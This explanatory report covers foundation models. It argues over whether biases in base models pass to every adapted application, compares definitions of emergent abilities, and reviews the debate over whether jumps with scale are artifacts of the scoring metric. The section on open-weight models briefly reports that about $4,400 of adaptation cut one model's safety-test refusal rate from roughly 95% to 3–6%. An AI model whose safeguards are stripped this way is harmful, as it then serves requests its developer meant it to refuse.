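# Emergent abilities in large language models and the inheritance of bias by applications built on them

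## The claim that every application inherits a base model's flaws

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that a developer trains once on broad data such as text from the web and that many other people then adapt to their own tasks. The name dates from August 2021, when Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, a group of more than a hundred contributors convened at Stanford University, published a long survey of the field, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They sum up the importance of such models in two words. "Emergence" means that a system acquires its behaviour through training rather than explicit construction. "Homogenization" means that very different applications come to rely on the same methods and, since about 2019, on the same few models.

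Both trends are older than foundation models. In the machine learning of the 1990s, algorithms inferred how to do a task from examples, so programmers no longer had to spell out the steps, and one generic algorithm could serve many applications. With deep learning, from about 2010, models also learned which features of an image or a sentence matter, and one network design served many purposes. With foundation models, applications share the trained model itself, and whole abilities appear that nobody planned. The standard example is GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights), compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor. GPT-3 could do a new task using only instructions or examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. Its developers had neither trained it specifically to do this nor expected it.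 Later researchers often use "emergent ability" more narrowly, for an ability absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

Bommasani and colleagues thought the combination was risky because any flaw in a shared model is "blindly inherited by all adapted models". The flaws they had in mind included security holes and bias. They examined bias at length, defining it as properties of a model that contribute to unjust treatment of people. For instance, a model may attach stereotypes to a religion, or handle African American English poorly because its training data contained little of it.

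### From pretraining to a finished application

A foundation model goes through several stages before it reaches a product's users, and at each stage someone can remove or add a flaw. For example, Airbnb's AI assistant runs on a customised version of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

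The chain starts at Alibaba with pretraining. Developers gather an enormous body of text, and a program feeds it to the model piece by piece. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the program nudges the parameters so that the token that actually follows becomes more probable. The measure of error is the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

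Here $x_i$ is the token in position $i$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that always gave it a probability of one in a hundred would have a loss of 4.6. Scale is the size of the training run, measured in computation, parameters or data. Loss falls fairly regularly as scale grows.

Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text. Because people's writing contains their prejudices, lowering the loss favours reproducing those prejudices along with the grammar and the facts. A base model is a poor assistant. Given a customer's question, it may produce three more questions, as if continuing a web page of frequently asked questions.

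Adaptation covers every step that turns this base model into something fit for a purpose. The developer usually starts with post-training, which produces a general assistant. Post-training includes further training on sample requests paired with good answers, and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. A company downstream can then fine-tune the assistant, which changes the weights by continuing the training on a smaller dataset of the company's own, such as old support cases. Or it can use only prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged and steers the model with text placed before the customer's message, such as an instruction never to promise a refund.

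Even then, the adapted model is only one part of the application. A typical support assistant looks up the relevant policy and booking and adds them to the prompt. A filter checks the draft reply for abusive or forbidden content, and hard cases go to a human agent. Bommasani and colleagues themselves stressed these layers, writing that a model capable of toxic output "might be tolerable" if its users take suitable precautions downstream. The layers complicate measurement. A researcher can test the base model directly, for what the literature calls upstream or intrinsic bias, or test the finished application, for downstream or extrinsic bias. A result for one does not establish whether the other is biased.

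### The argument in four premises

The case for inheritance runs through several chapters of the Stanford survey. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. Base models contain biases.
2. Adaptation leaves those biases in place.
3. The biases that remain affect what the application does.
4. A few base models underlie most applications.

Therefore the same biases appear in every application.

Bommasani and colleagues offered some support for each step. They cited earlier measurements of stereotypes in language models as evidence that bias was present. They expected bias to survive adaptation because developers generally intend to adapt the foundation model only lightly and rely on it for most of what the application does. They were more careful about the step from model to behaviour, and called a foundation model's biases "latent" because harm arises only once somebody adapts the model and puts it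 to use. On concentration, they observed that almost all the leading language systems of 2021 were adaptations of a handful of models, such as BERT and T5.

The premise about concentration explains why different applications would share the same biases. A bias could pass from a base model to an application even if every application had its own base model. But when many applications are built on the same model, they can all inherit the same bias, much as a defect in one widely used part can turn up in many makes of car. A person misjudged by one system may then be misjudged in the same way by others. This worry is known as algorithmic monoculture, though how far outcomes coincide is a separate empirical question. A few base models would also produce a few sets of biases rather than one. Bommasani and colleagues partly addressed this by pointing out that developers train on similar data, so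 separate base models are likely to pick up similar errors.

Emergence makes all of this worse because it hides the flaws. Nobody can find a prejudice by reading 175 billion parameters the way a programmer can read a rule that another programmer wrote. Testers look for the flaws that occur to them, and a model with abilities its makers did not foresee may well have unforeseen faults too. By the time someone finds a fault, many products may depend on the model. In 2021, a company that found a bias in its own application also had no automatic way to tell the base model's developer. The developer would need to compare several such reports to see that the fault lay in the shared model and not in one company's adaptation.

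### A universal claim or a tendency

Bommasani and colleagues vary in how strongly they state the claim. The abstract says the defects of the foundation model "are inherited" by all the adapted models. The introduction says AI systems "might inherit" the biases of a few models, but a few paragraphs later it uses the phrase "blindly inherited by all". The chapter on ethics adds the condition that people use the model "with minimal adaptation", and the chapter on fairness concludes that the inequities are not inevitable. Overall, they describe a strong tendency, though a few of their sentences state it as a universal rule.

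Later restatements have gone both ways. Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, wrote that biases in pretraining data "inevitably" affect how models behave. Their formal definition is more accommodating than their adverb:

$$CI = g\big(D_{down},\ f(D_{up}, M, A_{up}),\ A_{down}\big)$$

The inherited damage $CI$ depends on the pretrained model, which is the product $f$ of pretraining data $D_{up}$, model $M$ and pretraining algorithm $A_{up}$, and on the data $D_{down}$ and algorithm $A_{down}$ used to adapt it. The formula allows a good choice of adaptation to bring the damage close to zero. Not all of their evidence supports "inevitably" either. They cite a finding that fine-tuned models have roughly a 50% chance of inheriting certain security vulnerabilities from the pretrained model. That rate is serious but well below "all", and it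 concerns security rather than social bias. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey Bommasani co-wrote, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) made the milder claim that biases "can then propagate" to applications, and added that the source and impact of these biases are poorly understood.

The two readings need different evidence. The universal claim is false if even one application lacks a bias demonstrated in its base model. An application that passes a test for that bias may not be a sound counterexample, because the test can miss a bias that is still present, and Chen and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may only conceal a problem. Counterexamples alone cannot refute the claim that applications tend to inherit biases. Assessing that claim requires measuring how often biases carry over, and how strongly.

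The chances that a bias survives adaptation and that it then affects behaviour also multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a given bias survives adaptation in 80% of cases and, where it survives, changes the application's behaviour half the time. It would then affect 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of the applications built on that model. Each premise sounds fairly safe, yet most applications would be unaffected. If ten thousand applications share the model, though, four thousand would still have the same fault, so even the weaker claim is cause for concern.

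An application may show the same bias as its base model without having inherited it, because the fine-tuning data or the people who label it can introduce the bias independently. A count of applications that share their base model's bias can therefore include some that did not inherit it. To show transfer, an experimenter has to change the bias in the base model, keep the adaptation the same, and check whether the application's bias changes too.

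### Who builds on whose models in 2026

The premise that a few base models underlie most applications is the easiest of the four to check against the market, and it looks strong when measured by spending. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) is a yearly report on corporate AI from a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. 岳 (2026) presents its estimates in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, an article for a Chinese business daily. By these estimates, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take 69% of what companies spend on deploying AI, up from 50% a year earlier. In the narrower market for calling a language model from one's own software, Anthropic holds 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, which leaves 5% for everyone else.

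A second survey found a different leader among the same three suppliers. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported on 162 companies that had named a main platform for building AI agents. Of these, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic, so the three again make up about 68%. Both surveys count suppliers, but the premise is about base models. Each supplier sells several models and replaces them often, and outsiders seldom know which of them came from the same pretraining run.

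The link between an application and its base model is easier to see when the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Smalley's summary of the findings in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), companies adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads on the leading open-model repository, according to the investigators' figures in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

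*The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, found that the Qwen family overtook Meta's Llama in total downloads in September 2025 and reached 942 million by March 2026. Qwen is also the most common starting point for the adapted versions that people upload, while Llama and Google's Gemma each account for about 10% of those. But Qwen receives only 3% of American companies' spending on open models, according to Menlo's figures as 岳 gives them, while Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, receives 61%. This must be partly because a company that runs downloaded weights on rented servers owes the developer nothing. IANS reported that Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid no Chinese developer. Spending therefore understates how much is built on such models, though downloads probably overstate it because many never lead to a product.

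The base model behind an application can also stay hidden. House investigators found that Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot AI, and that the public learned of this only after an independent developer recognised the base model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the repository Hugging Face, reports that models at least two rounds of adaptation away from an original make up 7% of downloads. A company may not depend on a single base model, though. DoorDash told the investigators that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families at a cost of at least $5,000 each, and that it could switch away from most of them almost immediately, but that one, embedded in a larger system, might take six months to replace.

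The chairmen restated the inheritance claim in its universal form in the foreword to their findings, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). They wrote that a model can pass into product after product, "each carrying the original model's training and behavior without disclosing its origin". One of their own figures is hard to reconcile with that. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the investigation, the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu refused roughly 95% of the requests in a safety test, and an estimated $4,400 of work reduced the rate to between 3% and 6%. This shows that inexpensive adaptation can almost entirely remove a conspicuous trait of the underlying model. It is not a counterexample to the claim about base models, because developers typically instil refusals in post-training and a safeguard is hardly a bias.

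## What is meant by an emergent ability

Half of the Stanford argument is that emergence makes a model's flaws hard to find. But researchers use the word "emergence" in at least six senses, and an ability that is emergent in one sense may not be in another. People disagree about whether emergent abilities are real partly because they are checking different claims.

### Behaviour that training induces

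In the broadest sense, used by Bommasani and colleagues, a behaviour is emergent if training induces it and no programmer constructs it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that everything a neural network learns is emergent by this standard, because people design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of about a hundred papers, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci similarly found that some researchers use the term for anything that develops implicitly during pretraining.

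*Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023), a critique of common claims about language models, suggests the plainer name "learned properties" for whatever a model learns from its pretraining data. A term that covers every ability cannot distinguish the surprising ones. But the concern about hidden bias mostly depends on this broad sense, because a prejudice that nobody wrote down is hard to find whether it developed gradually or appeared all at once.

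### From "more is different" to a comparison of sizes

The physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", whose title became a slogan for emergence, argued that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, gives the example that a piece of gold is shiny but a single gold atom is not. In 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt applied the idea to machine learning, defining emergence as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale". It is hard to decide which changes are qualitative. For example, a model that gets 80% of its sums right may be different in kind from one that gets 1% right, or it may only be more accurate.

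Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, replaced that judgement with a comparison. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models" but is present in larger ones. Bommasani co-wrote both papers, though the meaning of the word changed between them. In a standard example, three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Wei and colleagues count the ability as emerging at 13 billion parameters, so by "present" they mean clearly better than guessing, not reliable.

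Wei and colleagues' one-line definition is broader than the phenomenon they had in mind. In the curves they collected, performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above that level. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, quotes a public exchange in which they said that abilities that arise smoothly are not emergent. Yet, as CSET noticed, the definition does not mention suddenness or unpredictability. It would therefore include a professional basketball player's skills, which the player lacked at age five and developed through years of small improvements.

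### Abilities that nobody trained for

Other researchers call an ability emergent when a model has it without explicit training, whatever the model's size. Studies of analogical and legal reasoning in language models have used the word this way. Rogers and Luccioni show that "without explicit training" can refer to two very different claims.

On the weaker reading, an emergent ability is one that the developers did not know they were training the model for. ChatGPT, for example, could produce plausible, though often illegal, chess moves. Its developers need not have planned this, since the web is full of chess records. Rogers and Luccioni remark that if emergence means only this, training a language model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web".

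In the stronger sense, an ability is emergent if the model could not have learned it from anything in its training data. Showing this would require searching the data for anything relevantly similar to the test, and Rogers and Luccioni knew of no method that went much beyond finding exact matches. Outsiders cannot search the data at all for commercial models whose data is secret. Rogers and Luccioni knew of no evidence for any emergent ability in this sense.

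### A threshold in loss

Size is a poor guide to what a model can do. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, because its developers trained it on more text and filtered the text better. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, therefore put pretraining loss where Wei and colleagues had put size. An ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. With performance rescaled so that guessing scores zero,

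$$\text{performance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ rises as the loss falls. To connect this with size, they use a known regularity. For a fixed amount of training text, a model with $N$ parameters has a loss of about

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large the model grew, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to measurements. The ability then appears once $N$ exceeds $N_0(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$.

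Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\eta$ is 2.0 and $L_\infty$ is 1.5. The model then needs more than $4N_0$ parameters. If the developers use more of the same text and $L_\infty$ falls to 1.0, this threshold falls to $N_0$. The definition is attractive because the loss threshold stays the same when the size threshold changes.

The drawback of using loss is that it depends on the training text and on how a developer divides text into tokens. Du and colleagues concede that losses from models trained on different collections of text are not directly comparable. One remedy is to measure every model's loss on the same text. Wei and colleagues had already done something similar, plotting MMLU scores against how well models predicted a set of Wikipedia articles.

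### Four properties that come apart

Talk of emergent abilities tends to run together novelty, sharpness, unpredictability and lack of explicit training. Each can occur without the other three.

Novelty means that a system has a property its parts lack or, in the scale-based version, that smaller systems lack. McKenzie treats novelty as the defining feature of emergence and holds that nobody has established whether the other features are necessary or sufficient. Havlík gives the example of a network that recognises cats, which no single neuron in it can do. Its developers trained it to do this, and its accuracy may well have risen slowly and predictably.

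Sharpness is a large change over a small range of scale. Water's density drops abruptly when it boils, but McKenzie sees no difference in kind between liquid and gas, because a suitable path of pressures and temperatures leads from one to the other with no abrupt change at all. Something similar can happen with a test score. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, imagines a hidden skill that grows steadily with scale $s$ as $a\log s + b$, and a test that a model passes only when the skill exceeds $\tau$. The result flips from fail to pass at

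$$s = e^{(\tau - b)/a}$$

Anyone who had measured the skill in a few small models could predict where the flip would occur, and it would be just as sharp if the developers had trained for the test. Sharpness is also hard to establish from a handful of models. Rogers and Luccioni expect that many apparent jumps would look more gradual if models of intermediate size were included.

Whether an ability is unpredictable depends partly on the people predicting it. Physicists discovered superconductivity by experiment and explained it only later. Likewise, an ability that surprised everyone could become predictable once someone found the right formula, even if the models stayed the same. Forecasters can also be wrong about a familiar skill that developers train for and that improves smoothly. According to CSET, researchers in a 2021 forecasting competition run by Steinhardt dramatically underestimated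 how well language models would do on certain tasks a year later.

Wei and colleagues infer from their definition that emergent abilities are unpredictable, because if small models score at chance, their scores contain no trend to extend. This is true of the scores, but other measurements might still have given warning, as Zhao's hidden skill illustrates.

Abilities can also develop predictably without explicit training. GPT-3, given only examples in its prompt, beat systems built specifically for TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark. Scores on TriviaQA had risen smoothly and predictably with model size, so Wei and colleagues say the ability is "not necessarily emergent".

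### The objection from complexity science

The harshest critics of the scale-based usage come from the study of complex systems, the field that made the word popular. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), writing from the Santa Fe Institute, say in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a system shows emergence when it reorganises in a way that permits a much shorter, higher-level description, and that description predicts what the system will do without the low-level detail. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from bulk quantities such as pressure, ignoring the position and momentum of every molecule. The equivalent for a language model would be a small set of internal variables that accounts for an ability and allows researchers to ignore the individual weights.

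They list five conditions, at least some of which typically hold where there is emergence:

- Adding more parts produces a new internal organisation.
- A rapid or discontinuous change produces one.
- The system makes use of compressed internal representations.
- It discovers new basic elements in which to encode regularities.
- What it learns on one task helps it to solve others.

For the first two, the new organisation must also allow a new description, so neither growth nor suddenness is enough. Emergence also does not have to be sudden.

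A jump in a benchmark score does not show emergence, because the score records outward behaviour and a leap from 8% to 80% in addition has several possible causes. The network may have reorganised itself around a compact procedure for adding, or it may have memorised more sums. Training may also have gradually assembled a procedure that works only when complete, in which case the score leaps although nothing has emerged. Krakauer and colleagues also distrust the comparison with freezing or boiling, since temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" covers billions of interdependent parameters and an enormous body of text. A language model also learns arithmetic from text that contains a great deal of it, whereas nobody trains a quartz crystal to produce a voltage under pressure.

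Krakauer and colleagues consider OthelloGPT one of the more promising examples, although it involves no increase in scale. Researchers trained this network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. But another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network relied on it to predict moves.

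Wei and colleagues could fairly reply that they never claimed to have found a reorganisation. They call theirs a "focused definition", grant that people can reasonably interpret emergence in many ways, and leave open why the abilities appear. Their definition is also useful to a company about to release a larger model, which wants to know whether the model can do things that the last one could not, such as break into a computer. For that purpose, it does not matter whether the ability has a tidy internal mechanism. Anyone with a family of models and a test can check the scale-based claim, whereas Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence for their own kind of emergence incomplete in every case they considered.

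The word "emergent" can be defended as a label for an observation, but not as an explanation. Saying that a large model can add numbers because the ability emerged adds nothing to the fact that small models could not. Havlík illustrates the same limitation with a thought experiment. If people had only ever built large models, no ability would count as emergent by scale, though the models themselves would be the same.

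Zhao suggests a way to keep both ideas. A jump would make an ability a candidate for "mechanistic emergence", but the ability would qualify only if researchers found an internal mechanism that differs in kind from the one in smaller models. The evidence should include interventions, such as disabling the mechanism to see whether the ability disappears. Zhao's examples include induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Researchers have connected these heads with in-context learning.

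### Four cases compared

Three of the cases in the table have already been discussed: three-digit addition, in-context learning in GPT-3 and GPT-3's smoothly improving quiz answers. In the fourth, a smaller model gains an ability through something other than size. The 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM performs above chance on 14 tasks on which the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 do little better than guessing. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training text, with more code and more languages, may be responsible, along with differences in design. Nobody had run the expensive experiment needed to separate the effects of training text and design.

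| Sense of "emergent" | Three-digit addition | In-context learning in GPT-3 | Smoothly improving quiz answers | PaLM's 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced, not constructed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantity becomes quality | Arguable | Yes | No | Doubtful if better data did it |
| Absent in small models, present in large | Yes | On some tasks | No | Not across families |
| Developers did not train for it specifically | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
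| Nothing in the data to learn it from | Unlikely | Doubtful | No | Unknown |
| Present only below a certain loss | Probably | On some tasks | No | Losses not comparable |
| Compact higher-level description | Not shown | Candidate mechanism | Not shown | Not shown |

In-context learning fits the scale-based definition awkwardly because it is a way of doing many tasks. Wei and colleagues examine whether a model can succeed from examples in its prompt, and the results differ by task. In-context learning may also depend more on the training data than is commonly thought. Rogers and Luccioni cite experiments in which it appeared only when the training sequences were structured like the test sequences.

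PaLM's tasks show that "smaller" and "larger" have no clear meaning across models with different data and designs. Wei and colleagues accept this, writing that the scale at which an ability appears is not one of its fixed properties. Zhao builds the dependence into the definition of an ability:

$$A_s = \mathbb{E}\big[m(M_s, x, y)\big]$$

$M_s$ is the model at scale $s$ in a stated series, $x$ is a question and $y$ its correct answer, both drawn from a stated collection, and $m$ is the scoring rule. $A_s$ is the average score of $M_s$. The same ability may no longer look emergent if the series, collection or scoring rule changes.

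In this report, an emergent ability is one that the larger models in a family have and the smaller ones lack. A family is a set of models whose design and training data are as similar as possible, and a model lacks an ability if it scores no better than chance on a stated test. The definition does not depend on how sharply the ability appears, whether anyone could have predicted it, or what happens inside the network. A bias can do harm without being emergent in this sense, and Wei and colleagues make the same point about the social risks of language models.

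## Sudden jumps with scale and the choice of metric

Since 2023, much of the dispute about emergent abilities has been over how many of the reported jumps would still appear under a different scoring rule.

### The jumps reported in 2022

Wei and colleagues plotted test scores against the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's score stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of training. It began to rise at about 2 × 10²² operations, with 13 billion parameters. LaMDA's score began to rise at about 10²³ operations, with 68 billion parameters.

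In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, the models GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested training a different kind of network. But PaLM, which kept the same general design, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations.

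Wei and colleagues also called a technique emergent if it helped only large models. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt leads the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. This did not beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems until models were trained with about 10²³ operations. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reported that it allowed PaLM, trained with about 10²⁴ operations, to solve 57% of GSM8K, a set of such problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has since reached 96.4%, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

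The table gives the scale at which some of the abilities first appeared.

| Ability or technique | Training operations | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Written working for eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | LaMDA, 40 million parameters |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | 2.3 × 10²² | GPT-3, 13 billion |
| Chain of thought on word problems | 1.3 × 10²³ | LaMDA, 68 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3, 175 billion |
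| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| Word in Context | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | PaLM, 540 billion |

Two of the co-authors also sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a crowdsourced collection of tests for language models. They classified 67 tasks, about a third, as emergent, 25 of them with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. Performance improved smoothly on another 58, no model beat guessing on 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these descriptions.

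Wide gaps between model sizes can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. PaLM came in three versions, each roughly eight times the size of the last, and GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

### How a smooth improvement can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. They used "emergent ability" to mean a change that is both sharp and unpredictable, which is narrower than Wei and colleagues' one-line definition.

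Their argument starts from the premise that loss falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration, they let the loss per token of a model with $N$ parameters follow a power law, where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, that probability is $p = e^{-\ell(N)}$, which also rises smoothly. Now suppose the answer is $L$ tokens long ($L$ here is a length, not a loss) and earns credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

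$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L} = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}$$

Schaeffer and colleagues contrast this threshold metric with token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. If the answer needs only replacements, the expected distance is $L(1-p)$, which falls linearly as $p$ rises.

| Chance $p$ that a token is right | Loss per token | All 5 tokens right | All 20 tokens right | Expected errors in 5 tokens | Expected errors in 20 tokens |
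|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.0008 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.6 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two-fifths of the errors, but a model still almost never gets a whole 20-token answer right. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.97 increases the share of fully correct answers from one in eight to more than one in two. Someone who saw only the accuracies on whole answers would conclude that the models at 0.5 and 0.7 could not do the task.

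The formula fits the standard example, three-digit addition, surprisingly well. The negative logarithms of GPT-3's scores at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters (1% and 8%) are 4.6 and 2.5, which gives an $\alpha$ of about −0.9. Extending the same power law to 175 billion parameters predicts an accuracy of 79%, and the actual accuracy was 80%. The calculation was made in hindsight on a single task, and it is sensitive to rounding. If the 6.7-billion-parameter model's true score was 0.5% or 1.5%, the prediction becomes 87% or 71%. Still, a jump from 8% to 80% can lie on a smooth curve.

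The formula also shows that the metric accounts for only part of the jump. Because $L$ only multiplies the loss, a longer answer has the same effect as a smaller model. With an $\alpha$ of −0.9, an answer four times as long needs about 4.7 times as many parameters for the same accuracy. On the usual logarithmic axis, a longer answer moves the curve to the right without making it steeper. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that GPT-3 managed longer sums only at a larger size. The steepness depends on $\alpha$, which sets how fast the loss on the task falls with size. The slides for ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026) use an exponent of 10 to draw a very abrupt curve from the same formula. All-or-nothing scoring explains the long flat stretch at the start, but not why the loss on addition falls so quickly.

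Small test sets can also hide early progress, making a small model look wholly incapable. In the table, a model with a $p$ of 0.7 gets about one 20-token answer in 1,250 right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 92% chance of scoring zero. The test would need about 3,750 questions to give it a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. One of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined closely, on logical arguments, had only 32 questions.

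### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits, but the improvement looked smooth when they scored the same answers by token edit distance. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts.

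These results show that the small models were not completely incapable. They are weaker evidence of smoothness, because they include no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and almost any curve could fit across a gap that wide. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci) also notes that the edit-distance curves are somewhat irregular and that Schaeffer and colleagues give no statistical test of the fit. It further objects that the plots based on extra questions use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. That axis is useful for checking whether a small score is really zero, but the rise is still large.

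The next test was a survey of BIG-Bench. If jumps came from the models, Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned, they should appear under all sorts of reasonable scores. To search for them they used a measure from the BIG-Bench project. For scores $y_1, y_2, \dots$ from models in order of size, the emergence score is

$$E = \frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

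with a minus sign if the best score comes from a smaller model than the worst. A high value means that the whole improvement is large compared with a typical step. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most five showed possible emergence. In a separate set of labels that Jason Wei had assigned by hand, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit when the right option has the highest probability.

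How much the 92% means depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most of them do, most jumps will appear there whatever the cause. Berti and colleagues also consider the cut-off for the emergence score, which they give as 100, far too strict. They imagine four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which gives an emergence score of 8.5. The score misses this obvious jump even at the cut-off of about 20 that they prefer, so it is a poor way to count jumps.

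Schaeffer and colleagues add that some jumps may be flukes, because BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They estimate about a million combinations, but the figures they multiply (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) give 88,000, which is still enough for some impressive curves to appear by chance.

They also looked at multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped. When they replaced the grade with the Brier score, a continuous metric, the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gives to the right option. Berti and colleagues count three tasks in this evidence.

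For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. They got similar results with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if every character in a group was right. These results show that a metric can create a jump, but they don't establish that metrics created the jumps in language models, since other causes could produce the same curve.

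### Multiple choice, falling loss and partial credit

Wei and colleagues reported several of the jumps on multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to pick an option, not get a whole string of tokens right. By their count, arithmetic had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, while analogical reasoning and telling word senses apart had some of the highest. They therefore called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation" of the jumps.

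Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading also has a threshold. If a model gives the right one of two options a probability of 0.49 on every question, and a slightly larger model gives it 0.51, the score goes from 0 to 100%. But questions in a real test differ in difficulty, so they would normally cross 0.5 at different model sizes, and the average score would climb gradually. For the score on a whole test to jump, many questions have to cross at about the same size, and the scoring rule does not explain why they would. LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which supports the reply for those tasks. In other models, though, Du and colleagues found that the jump on MMLU remained under the same score.

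Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA's loss on the correct answers kept improving among models of up to 27 billion parameters, though their scores stayed close to chance. The small models were therefore improving in a way the scores didn't show. Wei and colleagues still considered the tasks emergent, since nothing in the loss indicated when the scores would start to rise. On the three tasks with free-form answers, the loss curve also bent at the scale where the score began to rise sharply.

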